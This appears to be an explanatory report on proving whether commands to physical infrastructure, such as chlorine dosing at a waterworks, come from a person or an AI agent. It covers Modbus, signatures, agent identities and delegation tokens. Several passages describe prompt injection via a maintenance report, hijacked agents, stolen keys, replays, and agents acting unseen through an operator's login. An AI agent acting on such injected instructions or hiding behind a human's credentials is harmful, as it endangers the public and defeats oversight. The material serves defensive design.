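# Attesting whether a command to physical infrastructure came from a human or an AI agent

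## How a control command travels and what its source can mean

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor and operate physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the air handling of an office block. A control command is a message on such a network that changes something, such as a valve position or a target temperature, rather than only reading data. For a long time people had little reason to ask who or what had issued a command, because it came from either a person in a control room or a program that an engineer had written and tested, and outsiders could not get onto the network.

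An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision. It can issue the same commands as a human operator, sometimes through the operator's account. Attesting a command's source means attaching a verifiable, usually signed, statement of who or what produced the command. Equipment can then refuse commands from the wrong source, and investigators can trace commands afterwards. Engineers and officials disagree about whether the statement should name the agent, the person behind the agent, or a person who approved the exact command. Some would rather check the command itself, regardless of who or what sent it.

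### From the screen to the pump

Every set-up of this kind relies on a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how one works. A sensor takes a measurement, and a controller compares it with a set point, the value the controller has to hold. The controller then works out a correction, which an actuator such as a valve or a breaker carries out. Loops run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and the individual corrections are automatic. An operator sends a new set point from a screen called a human-machine interface.

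The supervisory system sits between the screen and the loop. In a waterworks this is usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that gathers readings from scattered sites and sends instructions back. The operator's entry goes to a control server, which turns it into a message for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that runs the loop on site. The PLC then drives the pump. In one layout that NIST describes, the server polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed. An AI agent can skip the screen and call the supervisory system's API, the entry point for other software. From the control server onward, its request travels exactly as the operator's does.

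Engineers use the Purdue model to sort a plant's equipment and networks into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA and operator screens at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 hold the company's business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies, places predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and large language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent built on a language model that changes a set point would be acting on the control system from the business networks, and the nine agencies do not treat that as typical practice.

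### Equipment that AI already commands

K-water, South Korea's public water company, has let predictive models run whole treatment plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a company presentation, describes AI control of all eight treatment processes. Every one to five minutes, the system takes in live measurements, predicts what each process needs and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules accordingly. For chemical dosing, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, recognising conditions such as high turbidity and heavy rainfall, and predicts a dose with a regression model. Its outputs include the chlorine rate. Previously, an operator ran a laboratory test, consulted a reference table and adjusted the dose by hand, and responding to a sudden change in the water took more than half an hour.

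The models use conventional machine learning methods, such as random forests. K-water has also partnered with OpenAI, but the dosing models that Shin lists are not language models. The system is still an AI agent under the definition above because the models choose a dose and apply it.

Outside accounts agree with Shin's. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, summarising presentations that covered K-water's Hwaseong plant, reported that humans are only minimally involved in setting the chemical injection rates. After its leaders toured the site, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) described AI running the inlet valves and the chemical dosing. Both probably relied on what their hosts told them. It is less clear how many plants use the system. Shin says 43, while Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* describes the extension to more than 40 other sites as still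 under way.

In a second case, Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data-centre cooling, announced in March a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and reward) that sends set-point commands to the units pumping coolant through racks of AI chips. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes. The agent monitors the racks' power draw instead and acts before the heat arrives. Phaidra reports that temperature overshoots shrank by 75 to 80 per cent in live production tests, some of them at the cloud company CoreWeave, and that the two companies are now extending the agents across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. The performance figures should be treated with caution because they come from the vendor, but its claim that the agent sends set points in production at a named customer is much easier to believe.

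Electric utilities seem more cautious. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs keep them from using it more widely. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Shin and Phaidra also don't explain how an investigator would tell an AI's write from an operator's.

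### One dose, three senders

For example, a water plant may need to raise its chlorine dose from 1.8 to 2.4 milligrams per litre because chlorine breaks down faster in the pipes in warm weather.

- In case A, an operator named Ana types 2.4 at her screen.
- In case B, an AI agent sends the change through the API with a cryptographic key of its own. It acts under a delegation from Ana, a recorded grant that lets it adjust the dose on her behalf.
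- In case C, an AI agent sends the change through Ana's login, using her password or a session she has left open.

Suppose that the control server and the PLC communicate by Modbus, a protocol that has linked industrial devices since 1979. In all three cases the server can send the PLC the same twelve bytes, written in hexadecimal:

`00 01 00 00 00 06 01 06 00 10 00 F0`

| Bytes | Field | Meaning in this message |
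|---|---|---|
| 00 01 | Transaction identifier | A number for matching the reply to the request |
| 00 00 | Protocol identifier | Zero stands for Modbus |
| 00 06 | Length | Six more bytes follow |
| 01 | Unit identifier | The device that should receive the command |
| 06 | Function code | Write one register |
| 00 10 | Register address | Address 16, where this plant keeps the chlorine set point |
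| 00 F0 | Register value | 240, which this plant reads as 2.40 mg/L |

The first seven bytes follow the layout in Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006), and the other five follow Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006). No field identifies the sender. The unit identifier specifies the receiver, typically a device on a serial line behind a gateway. The message also contains no reference to chlorine. By this plant's convention, address 16 holds the set point and 240 stands for 2.40. Before the change, the register held 180, or 00 B4.

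When the command arrives, the PLC checks that it supports the function, that the register exists and that the value is permissible. For this kind of write, the value check rejects nothing, because the specification permits every number that two bytes can hold, up to 65,535. A dose of 655.35 mg/L would pass unless the engineers had programmed their own limits into the PLC. If the checks pass, the PLC stores the number and returns the same twelve bytes as confirmation.

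Modbus does allow one check on the sender. The PLC can hold a list of permitted network addresses and close connections from any others. But an address identifies a machine, and in all three cases the machine that connects to the PLC is the control server, so the check cannot tell those cases apart. An agent that bypassed SCADA and contacted the PLC directly would have a different address, and the list might stop it, but the address still would not reveal that the sender was an agent. Morrison (2026) writes in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* that Modbus, the similar protocol DNP3 and their peers authenticate a command largely by its position on the network, and hardly at all by anything the sender has proved. That document is a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no standing as a standard. According to the Modbus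 Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides*, a newer variant, Modbus Security, adds certificates for the devices at both ends.

Case B can look different in the supervisory system's log, one step back up the path, because the agent used its own key and the log can list it. Cases A and C both appear under Ana's name, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the login and the message.

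### Five questions inside "who sent it?"

"Who sent it?" combines five questions: which machine sent the command, which account the sender used, on whose authority the command was sent, who approved it, and who or what composed it, for example by choosing 2.4 rather than 2.2. The useful answer to the first question is the machine where the command originated, because the PLC communicates only with the control server.

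| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ana's workstation | The agent's host computer | Wherever the agent runs, possibly Ana's workstation |
| Account | Ana's | The agent's own | Ana's |
| Authority | Ana's, as an employee | Ana's, by delegation | Ana's if she allowed it, otherwise nobody's |
| Approval of this command | Ana | Nobody, unless the plant demands approval for each change | Nobody, though the log suggests Ana |
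| Composition | Ana | The agent | The agent |

Morrison's draft separates several of these in a similar way. It would have equipment refuse an agent's command unless it came with proof of the agent's identity and a reference to the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. It would also require the principal's consent, a human's approval where the possible consequences are serious, and an audit record. According to Morrison, the agent's identity shows only which machine issued the command. Consent is a standing permission that the principal grants beforehand, while approval is a person's decision about one action, made at the time of that action. In case B, Ana has consented but has not approved any individual action.

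Morrison's list doesn't include composition, which makes sense for a scheme that deals only with commands from agents, where the composer seems obvious. But when people ask whether a human or an AI was behind a command, they usually mean who composed it, and no address, account or key is direct evidence of that.

Many commands fall between the three cases. An agent may draft the change to 2.4 and leave Ana to click "confirm". The account, authority and approval are then hers, but the number is the agent's, and her approval means more if she looked at the number than if she clicked from habit. Ana may instead set a goal, such as a minimum chlorine level at the far end of the network, and let the agent choose doses all night. She may then never see the individual commands. An agent may also hand the job to a second agent, which sends the command without ever having dealt with Ana.

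Record-keepers face a harder case if Ana asks a chatbot on her phone what dose suits the weather and types in its answer, because every technical trace in the plant would match case A. CISA and its partner agencies list recommendations that support operators' decisions among the uses of AI at level 3, so such advice is not unusual.

Some commands don't come directly from either a human or an AI agent. NIST describes small installations in which a PLC runs a closed loop with minimal human involvement. Somebody may have written the PLC's program years ago. If an AI agent has since revised it, the PLC's commands to a pump still come from ordinary software, and the AI agent is only an indirect author. Whether such a command came from a human or an AI then has no clear answer, but a narrower question, such as who authorised the revision, might have one.

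### Identity, permission and proof

Authentication checks a claim of identity. If the password matches Ana's account, the system treats the sender as Ana. Authorisation decides what that identity may do. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026), who works for Okta, which sells identity software, illustrates the difference with a waterworks. An agent's permissions should specify the reservoir levels it must maintain, the pressure it must never exceed and the point at which it must call a human. If the agent instead inherits a broad permission to manage water systems, an attacker who hijacks it could raise chlorine to toxic levels.

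Kolhe's sample credential for an agent names the person in one field and the agent in another, permits writing to actuators, and expires. Kolhe recommends a lifetime of 5 to 60 minutes for physical operations. Case B would use a credential like this. In case C, the password is correct and Ana is allowed to change the dose, so authentication and authorisation both succeed without revealing the agent.

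A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Software computes the signature from the private key and the exact bytes of the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even one byte changes, such as when 00 F0 becomes 00 F1, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed those bytes, but not that Ana was at the keyboard. It also doesn't prove that the command is new, since a recording of last week's signed command would pass the same check. To counter such replays, Morrison's draft requires a nonce (a value meant for a single use) and a timestamp with a maximum age.

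An attestation is a verifiable statement, usually signed, about who or what produced a command or which software was running at the time. For example, an attestation could state, "Agent 7 sent this under Ana's delegation, which expires at six o'clock." The signature protects the wording against tampering, but the truth of the statement depends on what the signer could know. In case C, the control server could sign a true statement that the command arrived through Ana's account, but the statement would not mention the agent.

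## The view that every AI agent should sign as itself

The AI agent raised the chlorine dose with its own key in case B and with Ana's login in case C. Some engineers and officials want every agent to work as in case B, with its own cryptographic key and name in the log. They also want organisations to stop letting agents log in under a person's name.

The simplest argument for this view is that people can later tell from the log which person or agent issued each command. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns against lending human credentials to agents because investigators then cannot tell the agent's actions from the person's. It also warns against sharing one account among several agents. If two agents adjust the pumps through the same account and one starts making bad changes, the log won't show which one to stop.

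Separate keys also make stopping an agent less disruptive. In case C, an administrator would have to change Ana's password or suspend her account to shut the agent out, possibly while she is handling an incident. In case B, the administrator withdraws the agent's key and Ana keeps working. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a strict version in which a deleted agent's replacement gets a new identity, even if it has the same name, code and configuration. The replacement has none of the old permissions until somebody grants them again.

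An agent that works across several systems is harder to stop than one that works in a single system. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that malfunctions and floods several online services with bad requests. Each service can revoke the access token it issued, but the agent can keep using the others. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, all the services can report it to the company that runs it, which can shut it down.

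The third argument is that an agent with its own identity can be given narrower permissions than a person. Ana's account probably lets her start pumps, silence alarms and change any set point, because nobody can predict what she will need in an emergency. The dosing agent only needs to write one set point within a range, such as 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L. AWS recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and adding a rule that stops agents from taking on human roles. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), which the identity software company sent to NIST, suggests pairing a long-lived identity with permissions that expire after a task or session. Investigators could then follow one agent's history over months even if its permissions changed daily.

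### The advice of six cyber security agencies

This view gained official support in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The agencies use "principal" in a common security engineering sense, to mean any identity to which a system can grant permissions. Under this definition, the agent is a principal even when it acts on Ana's authority.

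They recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised role. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and systems should refuse any unlisted agent or key. Agents should use mutual TLS to connect to services and to each other. TLS protects ordinary web traffic, where usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too.

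The agencies also want an agent to give a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, because a check at start-up can go out of date. Their example is a customer-support agent that keeps relying on stored permission decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. They also call for authorised commands to be cryptographically signed, but do not specify whose key should sign them.

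A signature on a command is better evidence of who sent it than a mutual TLS connection. Mutual TLS lets the server check who is at the other end of the connection, but the two ends then share the secret keys that protect the messages. The server's owner could therefore make up a recorded command, and an outsider could not tell. Signing the command itself takes the agent's private key, which the server does not have. The agencies' claim that mutual TLS ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot credibly deny having sent something, therefore seems too strong.

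In the same document, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They do not suggest that good identification makes a risky task acceptable. Changing the chlorine dose of a public water supply is hard to describe as low-risk, so a waterworks that gave its dosing agent a key, a registry entry and a certificate would follow the agencies' advice on identity but probably ignore their advice on where to use agents.

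The guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models, so K-water's dosing models are not its focus, although K-water could still give them keys. The agencies support their advice with invented scenarios rather than trials or reported incidents. The advice is the joint judgement of six expert bodies, and nobody has yet shown how much these measures reduce harm in practice.

### How a program gets its identity

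A registry is only useful if the right program holds the right key. If an engineer pastes a key into an agent's settings file, anyone who can read the file can copy the key. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, avoids this by relying on evidence from the machine and its operating system. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, does this with a central server and a helper program on each machine. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it involves no AI.

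For the dosing agent, the process would run as follows:

1. An engineer registers the agent with the server. The entry pairs an identifier, such as `spiffe://plant.example/dosing-agent`, with properties that the program must have, such as the operating-system account it runs under and its file path.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. On a machine rented from Amazon, it forwards an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks that document with Amazon. On the plant's own computer, it can use a private key stored in a security chip. The server then gives the helper a certificate.
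3. The helper downloads the entries for programs that may run on this machine. It requests a certificate for each one, and the server signs them.
4. The dosing agent starts and asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't present a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up that process's account, file path and other properties.
5. If the properties match the entry, the helper hands over the certificate with its private key. SPIFFE's name for this document is an SVID.

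The agent can now open a mutual TLS connection to the supervisory system and prove that it is `dosing-agent`. These documents are meant to be short-lived. In Google Cloud's version, each certificate lasts 24 hours and the system renews it automatically, so a copied certificate soon stops working.

SPIRE checks the machine, then the process. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts both projects, describes the second check as concerning how the program got onto the machine. Neither check examines the AI model. Suppose the dosing agent is a small program that sends its questions to a language model at another company, and that company switches to a new version of the model. The agent's account and file path stay the same, so it receives the same identity, although it may now choose different doses.

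### How a request carries a signature

A TLS connection only reaches the next machine. If the agent's request passes through a gateway that opens its own connection to the supervisory system, that system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A signature inside the request can pass through the gateway and reach the supervisory system. RFC 9421, the specification for HTTP Message Signatures, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is adapting it for bots and AI agents that visit websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's draft, which is not yet a standard.

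Suppose the dosing agent sends the new set point to the supervisory system's API, which here accepts web requests. The draft has different rules for different parts of the request:

| Part of the request | Value in the example | Must the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | `scada.plant.example` | Yes, unless it covers the full address instead |
| Address where the signer publishes its keys | `https://agents.plant.example` | Yes |
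| Creation time, expiry time, key fingerprint and a fixed tag | Valid for one minute from 10:00 | Yes |
| Method | `POST`, which here means "write" | No, but advisable |
| Path | `/setpoints/chlorine` | No, but advisable |
| Body | `{"mg_per_litre": 2.4}` | No |
| Nonce | A random value for one use | No |

A signature that covers only the required parts would be dangerous for control commands. Somebody who captured a signed request to read the chlorine level could attach the same signature to a command that set the dose to 24 mg/L, and the signature would still be valid until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. Signing only the required parts makes sense for the web, where most automated requests only fetch a page and have no body to protect. For a control command, the agent should also sign the method, the path and a digest of the body, a short value computed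 from the body's exact bytes. The receiver recomputes the digest, so changing the dose from 2.4 to 24 makes the check fail. To catch a replay of the unaltered command, the receiver also needs to remember recent nonces, which this draft does not require.

To find the key, the receiver adds the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` to the address in the request and downloads a list of public keys. The fingerprint in the request identifies the right key on the list. The receiver then uses the parts of the request as they arrived to rebuild the text that the sender signed, and checks the signature against it. It can store the list for later requests. The address serves as the agent's lasting name, so the owner can replace the key without losing the agent's history.

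Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is asking.

Some specialists doubt that the signature is strong enough even for the web. Patton (2025), an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared RFC 9421 might not be enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the TLS connection that carries it, so that a captured signature would fail on any other connection. But a gateway that opens a new connection would also break the tie. The Meunier and Major draft of September 2026 still works only at the level of the web request. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) might suit a plant better, because it applies the same kind of signature to programs that call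 one another inside an organisation's systems.

### What the identifier should record

A name such as `dosing-agent` helps to sort a log, but an investigator will want to know more. Chan and colleagues propose an ID made up of an identifier and attributes that describe the system behind it. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The identifier would have the form `system:instance`. The `system` part covers every copy of a system and changes when the underlying model changes. The `instance` part identifies one instance, roughly a single session with one user.

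For the dosing agent, the model and version would matter if the doses went wrong the day after an update. The deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the AI system, can shut it down. The instance number would distinguish the session working for Ana from another working for her colleague. Chan and colleagues also want links to any agent that started this one and any that it started, so that investigators can trace a command back through several agents. They would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company uses AI to interface with critical infrastructure.

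*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Its records have similar fields: an identifier, the agent's name and type, the base model and version, the human operator, and the works to which the agent contributed. The registry has no entry for a single session, which might matter less for a paper than for a command to open or close a valve.

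Chan and colleagues distinguish whether an ID is genuine from whether its contents are correct. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the receiver, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Signatures can help against all three, but they can't correct a mistake in the ID's contents. According to the same paper, as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. A plant's registry could go out of date in the same way if a supplier changed a model without telling the plant.

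A registry can be technically quite simple. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft for Web Bot Auth, proposes a common format for describing an agent. The registry lists the addresses where agents publish their keys, so each receiver still has to fetch the current keys.

### What companies have built since

In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs. Since then, large cloud companies have turned parts of the idea into products. Google Cloud gives each agent a SPIFFE identifier and a certificate, and when an agent acts for a user, the log lists both the agent and the user. AWS keeps a directory of agent identities and issues tokens that also name both. Google's sample identifier includes the organisation, service, project, location and agent name but not the model or version, so an investigator would have to find those elsewhere.

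Standards writers are mostly combining existing tools. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies established identity standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. The draft's first version required exactly one identifier per agent and rejected fixed API keys, according to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by the security vendor SecureW2. That title overstates the draft's standing, though an IETF working group had adopted the draft by September 2026. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of the people behind the draft, describes the problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

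That is believable for office software and cloud services but less clear for a waterworks. Google supports agent identities on three of its own services, while an agent on a plant's local server would need something like SPIRE. None of these products or drafts covers a pump controller that checks an agent's key. In the earlier Modbus example, the agent's proof would reach the control server but go no further.

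### Unsigned commands, stolen keys and hijacked agents

The scheme identifies only the agents that use their keys. Meunier and Major write that the receiver can infer nothing from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person or a program, and may or may not be hiding something. In case C the agent doesn't sign, and its command looks like Ana's. AWS's rule against agents taking on human roles would not detect the agent either, because it relies on a label that the agent's owner has to attach.

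Supporters can reply that a plant does not have to accept unsigned requests. The six agencies would refuse any key outside the registry. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services could demand an ID from any visitor that fails a test to tell humans from machines, although they expect such tests to become less reliable. A waterworks could open its API only to registered agents and leave its staff to use the operator screen. An unregistered agent would then have to work through the screen and pass as Ana, which is harder but still possible. The reply is stronger for the plant's own agents. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for clients that identify themselves honestly, and a plant can set up the agents it installs to do so.

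Anyone who steals an agent's key can sign commands as that agent. The six agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share between agents or protect badly. Monitoring tools may not detect the thief's commands because they appear under a trusted name. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can delete it from the published list, but receivers may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the list expire. A sample list in the draft allows storage for one day. A plant that runs its own list could choose a much shorter time.

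The usual defence is to make stolen credentials less useful. Google ties each access token to the agent's certificate, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it elsewhere. Daily expiry limits how long a copied certificate works. These measures do little against an intruder who already controls the agent's machine. In the SPIRE example, a malicious program running under the agent's account and from the agent's file path would pass the same checks and receive the same certificate. The six agencies also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, which would make that substitution harder.

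An attacker may not need the key. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with too many permissions, which an attacker takes over through a minor tool that the agent uses. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments under its own valid identity, and the logs look normal. A maintenance report with a hidden instruction to raise the dose could similarly mislead the dosing agent, and the agent's signature on the resulting command would still be valid. The key shows which program sent the command, but not why the model chose that dose.

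SpruceID, like Kolhe, relies on limited permissions to contain the damage. With the range suggested earlier, a hijacked agent could not set the dose to 24 mg/L, but it could still set it to 3.0 mg/L. This protection comes from the limit, not the signature, but separate identities let the plant apply one limit to the agent and another to Ana.

Sometimes the key does not identify a single agent. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the software vendor Solo.io, points out that common SPIFFE set-ups treat all copies of a program as identical. That is fine for a payment service whose copies all do the same thing, but two copies of an AI agent may be following different instructions for different people. *What 'is' Agent Identity?*, a later post from the same company, describes a system that loads agents into waiting programs, pauses them and later resumes them in different programs,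 so a program's identity does not show which agent it is running.

The later post argues that a program's identity can serve as the agent's identity if three conditions hold: each agent has a program to itself while it runs, a registry records which program that is, and the agent keeps the same identity when it restarts or moves. It also recommends setting permissions by agent type and recording each action under the instance that took it. An instance working for Ana could have fewer permissions than its type allows, but never more. A small plant with one dosing agent on one server could easily meet the three conditions. Meeting them would be harder for an agent that moves between several companies' systems, as the post acknowledges.

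Even a perfect record of the instance would not show who wanted the dose changed. *AICID* and SpruceID would link an agent's identity to a responsible person or organisation, but a plant would normally make that link when it installed the agent. The link, like the delegation in case B, would not show that Ana knew about that afternoon's change.

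## The view that every command should trace back to a responsible person

In case B, the log records that the dosing agent changed the chlorine dose under a delegation from Ana. Some engineers care more about Ana's part of that entry than the agent's. The agent may run as several copies for an hour, and the plant may replace it next month. Ana decided to let an agent change the chlorine dose, and an investigator can ask her why.

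These engineers still want agents to identify themselves, but they also want each command to arrive with evidence that its authority traces back, through however many agents, to a person or organisation entitled to grant it. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity and payment company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) write that an agent has no authority of its own and can only use what a principal has granted.

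### Tokens for the user, the agent and the grant

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for online services. A service that receives a request should be able to verify that the sender is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the requested action. An agent's key helps identify the agent, but the other two checks need something from the user.

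Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that already handle much of the login on the web. With OAuth 2.0, a user can let a calendar app read her airline bookings without giving it her airline password. She approves the request, and an authorization server issues the app an access token. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed statement about who logged in. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline, which suits an agent that adjusts doses all night.

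Under the proposal, Ana logs in to an identity provider, the server that vouches for users, and registers the dosing agent there. The agent then works with three tokens:

- The user's ID token describes Ana and is the same kind that ordinary logins use.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can hold just an identifier, or also the system's documentation and known limitations.
- The delegation token, which is new, authorises the agent to act for Ana. Ana signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can reuse it for a different agent. It also states when the grant ends or where to check whether she has withdrawn it.

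The receiver can learn what the agent cannot do as well as what it is allowed to do. South and colleagues imagine a physician's diagnostic agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it a specialist's video, which it cannot process. The agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its caveat. If the agent had presented its limitations, the portal could have asked for a human review.

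With this design, the agent may need a separate sign-in for each service, and the identity provider can see which services it uses. A waterworks could avoid the privacy problem by running its own provider, but it might then be unable to authorise a new dose when that server was down.

### Exchanging one token for another

The closest existing standard is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It lets a program swap a token it has received for one that works at the next service.

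Suppose Ana has put a planning agent in charge of the day's treatment, and the planner passes the chlorine job to the dosing agent along with a token. The dosing agent sends that token to the plant's authorization server, adds a token proving its own identity, and asks for access to the supervisory system. The server checks both tokens and the plant's policy, then signs and issues a new token with these contents:

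```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.plant.example",
  "aud": "https://scada.plant.example",
  "exp": 1782900600,
  "scope": "chlorine.write:1.5-2.5",
  "sub": "ana@plant.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://plant.example/dosing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://plant.example/planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Ana is the subject (`sub`), the person on whose behalf the request is made. The outer `act` identifies the dosing agent, which is the current actor, and the inner `act` identifies the planner, which acted earlier. The token works only at the supervisory system (`aud`) and expires at 10:10 UTC on 1 July 2026 (`exp`, in seconds since 1970). The plant defined its own format for the `scope` field because the standard leaves the field's meaning to each service.

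Under RFC 8693, the authorization server signs the token, while in South and colleagues' design Ana signs the delegation herself. Someone who broke into the server could therefore issue tokens in Ana's name under RFC 8693, but would also need her signing key to forge her delegation in the other design.

The standard also allows impersonation. If the dosing agent sends only Ana's token, the server can issue one that has Ana as its subject and no `act` field. The supervisory system then sees Ana as the sender, and the log looks like the one in case C, even though the agent never had her password. Such a token does trace the command to a responsible person, but identifying the agent as well requires delegation.

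### What a receiver may do with the earlier actors

Jones and colleagues allow the receiver to base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and include earlier actors just for information. If the plant's operators learned that an attacker had compromised the planner, the supervisory system could not refuse every token with the planner in its inner `act` without violating the standard. The authorization server would have to stop issuing those tokens.

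The inner entry also leaves out the planner's own limits and expiry time. The supervisory system therefore can't verify from the token that the planner was allowed to pass on a range of 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L, and has to rely on the server to have checked.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, consider this insufficient for long chains. In one of their examples, an on-call engineer starts an emergency software fix in critical infrastructure, an incident commander approves it and a security approver signs off. The service that installs the fix and the system that runs it both need all three names before they proceed. The draft adds rules for preserving and checking the whole chain. In its stronger versions, each actor signs a proof of its own step, and hashes link each step to the one before.

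The same draft says that ordinary token exchange is usually enough if nobody outside the issuing server needs to reason about the chain. A small waterworks with one authorization server and two agents may well meet that condition.

### Each grant has to fit inside the one before

A list of actors doesn't limit how much authority each of them passes on. That takes a narrowing rule, which engineers call attenuation: each grant's scope must be a subset of the previous one, and it must not expire later. If *S* is the set of commands that a grant permits and *t* is its expiry time, then for grant *i* and the next one:

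*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *t*ᵢ

Suppose the planner makes its grant to the dosing agent at 10:00, for ten minutes:

| Who holds the authority | Permitted dose (mg/L) | Until | 2.4 at 10:04? | 2.6 at 10:04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 to 4.0 | The plant changes her role | Yes | Yes |
| Planning agent | 1.0 to 3.0 | 18:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Dosing agent | 1.5 to 2.5 | 10:10 | Yes | No |

The dosing agent can set 2.4 but not 2.6, although Ana or the planner could set 2.6. At 10:11, the dosing agent's command for 2.4 would fail too. The planner could not give the dosing agent a range starting at 0.8, because the planner's own range starts at 1.0. A grant the planner made at 17:55 could last only five minutes.

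RFC 8693 doesn't impose this rule. It suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse but leaves the policy to the authorization server, so a badly configured server could give the dosing agent a wider range than the planner had. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), a draft from August, includes narrowing through token exchange in its profile without adding new token fields.

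A computer can easily compare two ranges of doses, but it has more trouble telling whether "keep the water safe to drink" falls within "run the plant economically". South and colleagues propose that a language model translate such instructions into structured rules about which resources the agent may use, that the user correct and approve the rules, and that ordinary software then enforce them. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

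### Tokens that the holder can narrow

It may be better for the planner not to contact a server every time it delegates a job. Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers published in 2014, let the planner restrict a token's permissions itself. Blackburn and colleagues build on this idea of delegating reduced authority.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, a short tag that only someone with the right key can compute. In the chlorine example:

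1. The supervisory system creates a token for Ana and computes its tag from the token's identifier and a secret root key.
2. Ana adds the conditions "dose from 1.0 to 3.0" and "before 18:00". For each condition, her software uses the current tag as the key for computing the next. It gives the planner the conditions and the last tag only.
3. The planner adds "dose from 1.5 to 2.5" and "before 10:10" in the same way, then passes the result to the dosing agent.
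4. When a command arrives, the supervisory system recomputes the tags from the root key. If the final tag matches, it checks every condition against the command.

The dosing agent can't remove the planner's conditions, because it would need an earlier tag, which it can't recover by reversing the hash. It can add "dose from 0.5 to 4.0", but the command still has to meet the older conditions. The rule therefore holds without anyone comparing one grant with another.

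Whoever checks a macaroon needs the secret root key, and could use that key to forge one. Biscuit, a later open-source design, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each block contains the public key for verifying the next. The holder receives the matching private key and can sign one more block of restrictions. Any device with the issuer's public key can check the whole token but can't create one.

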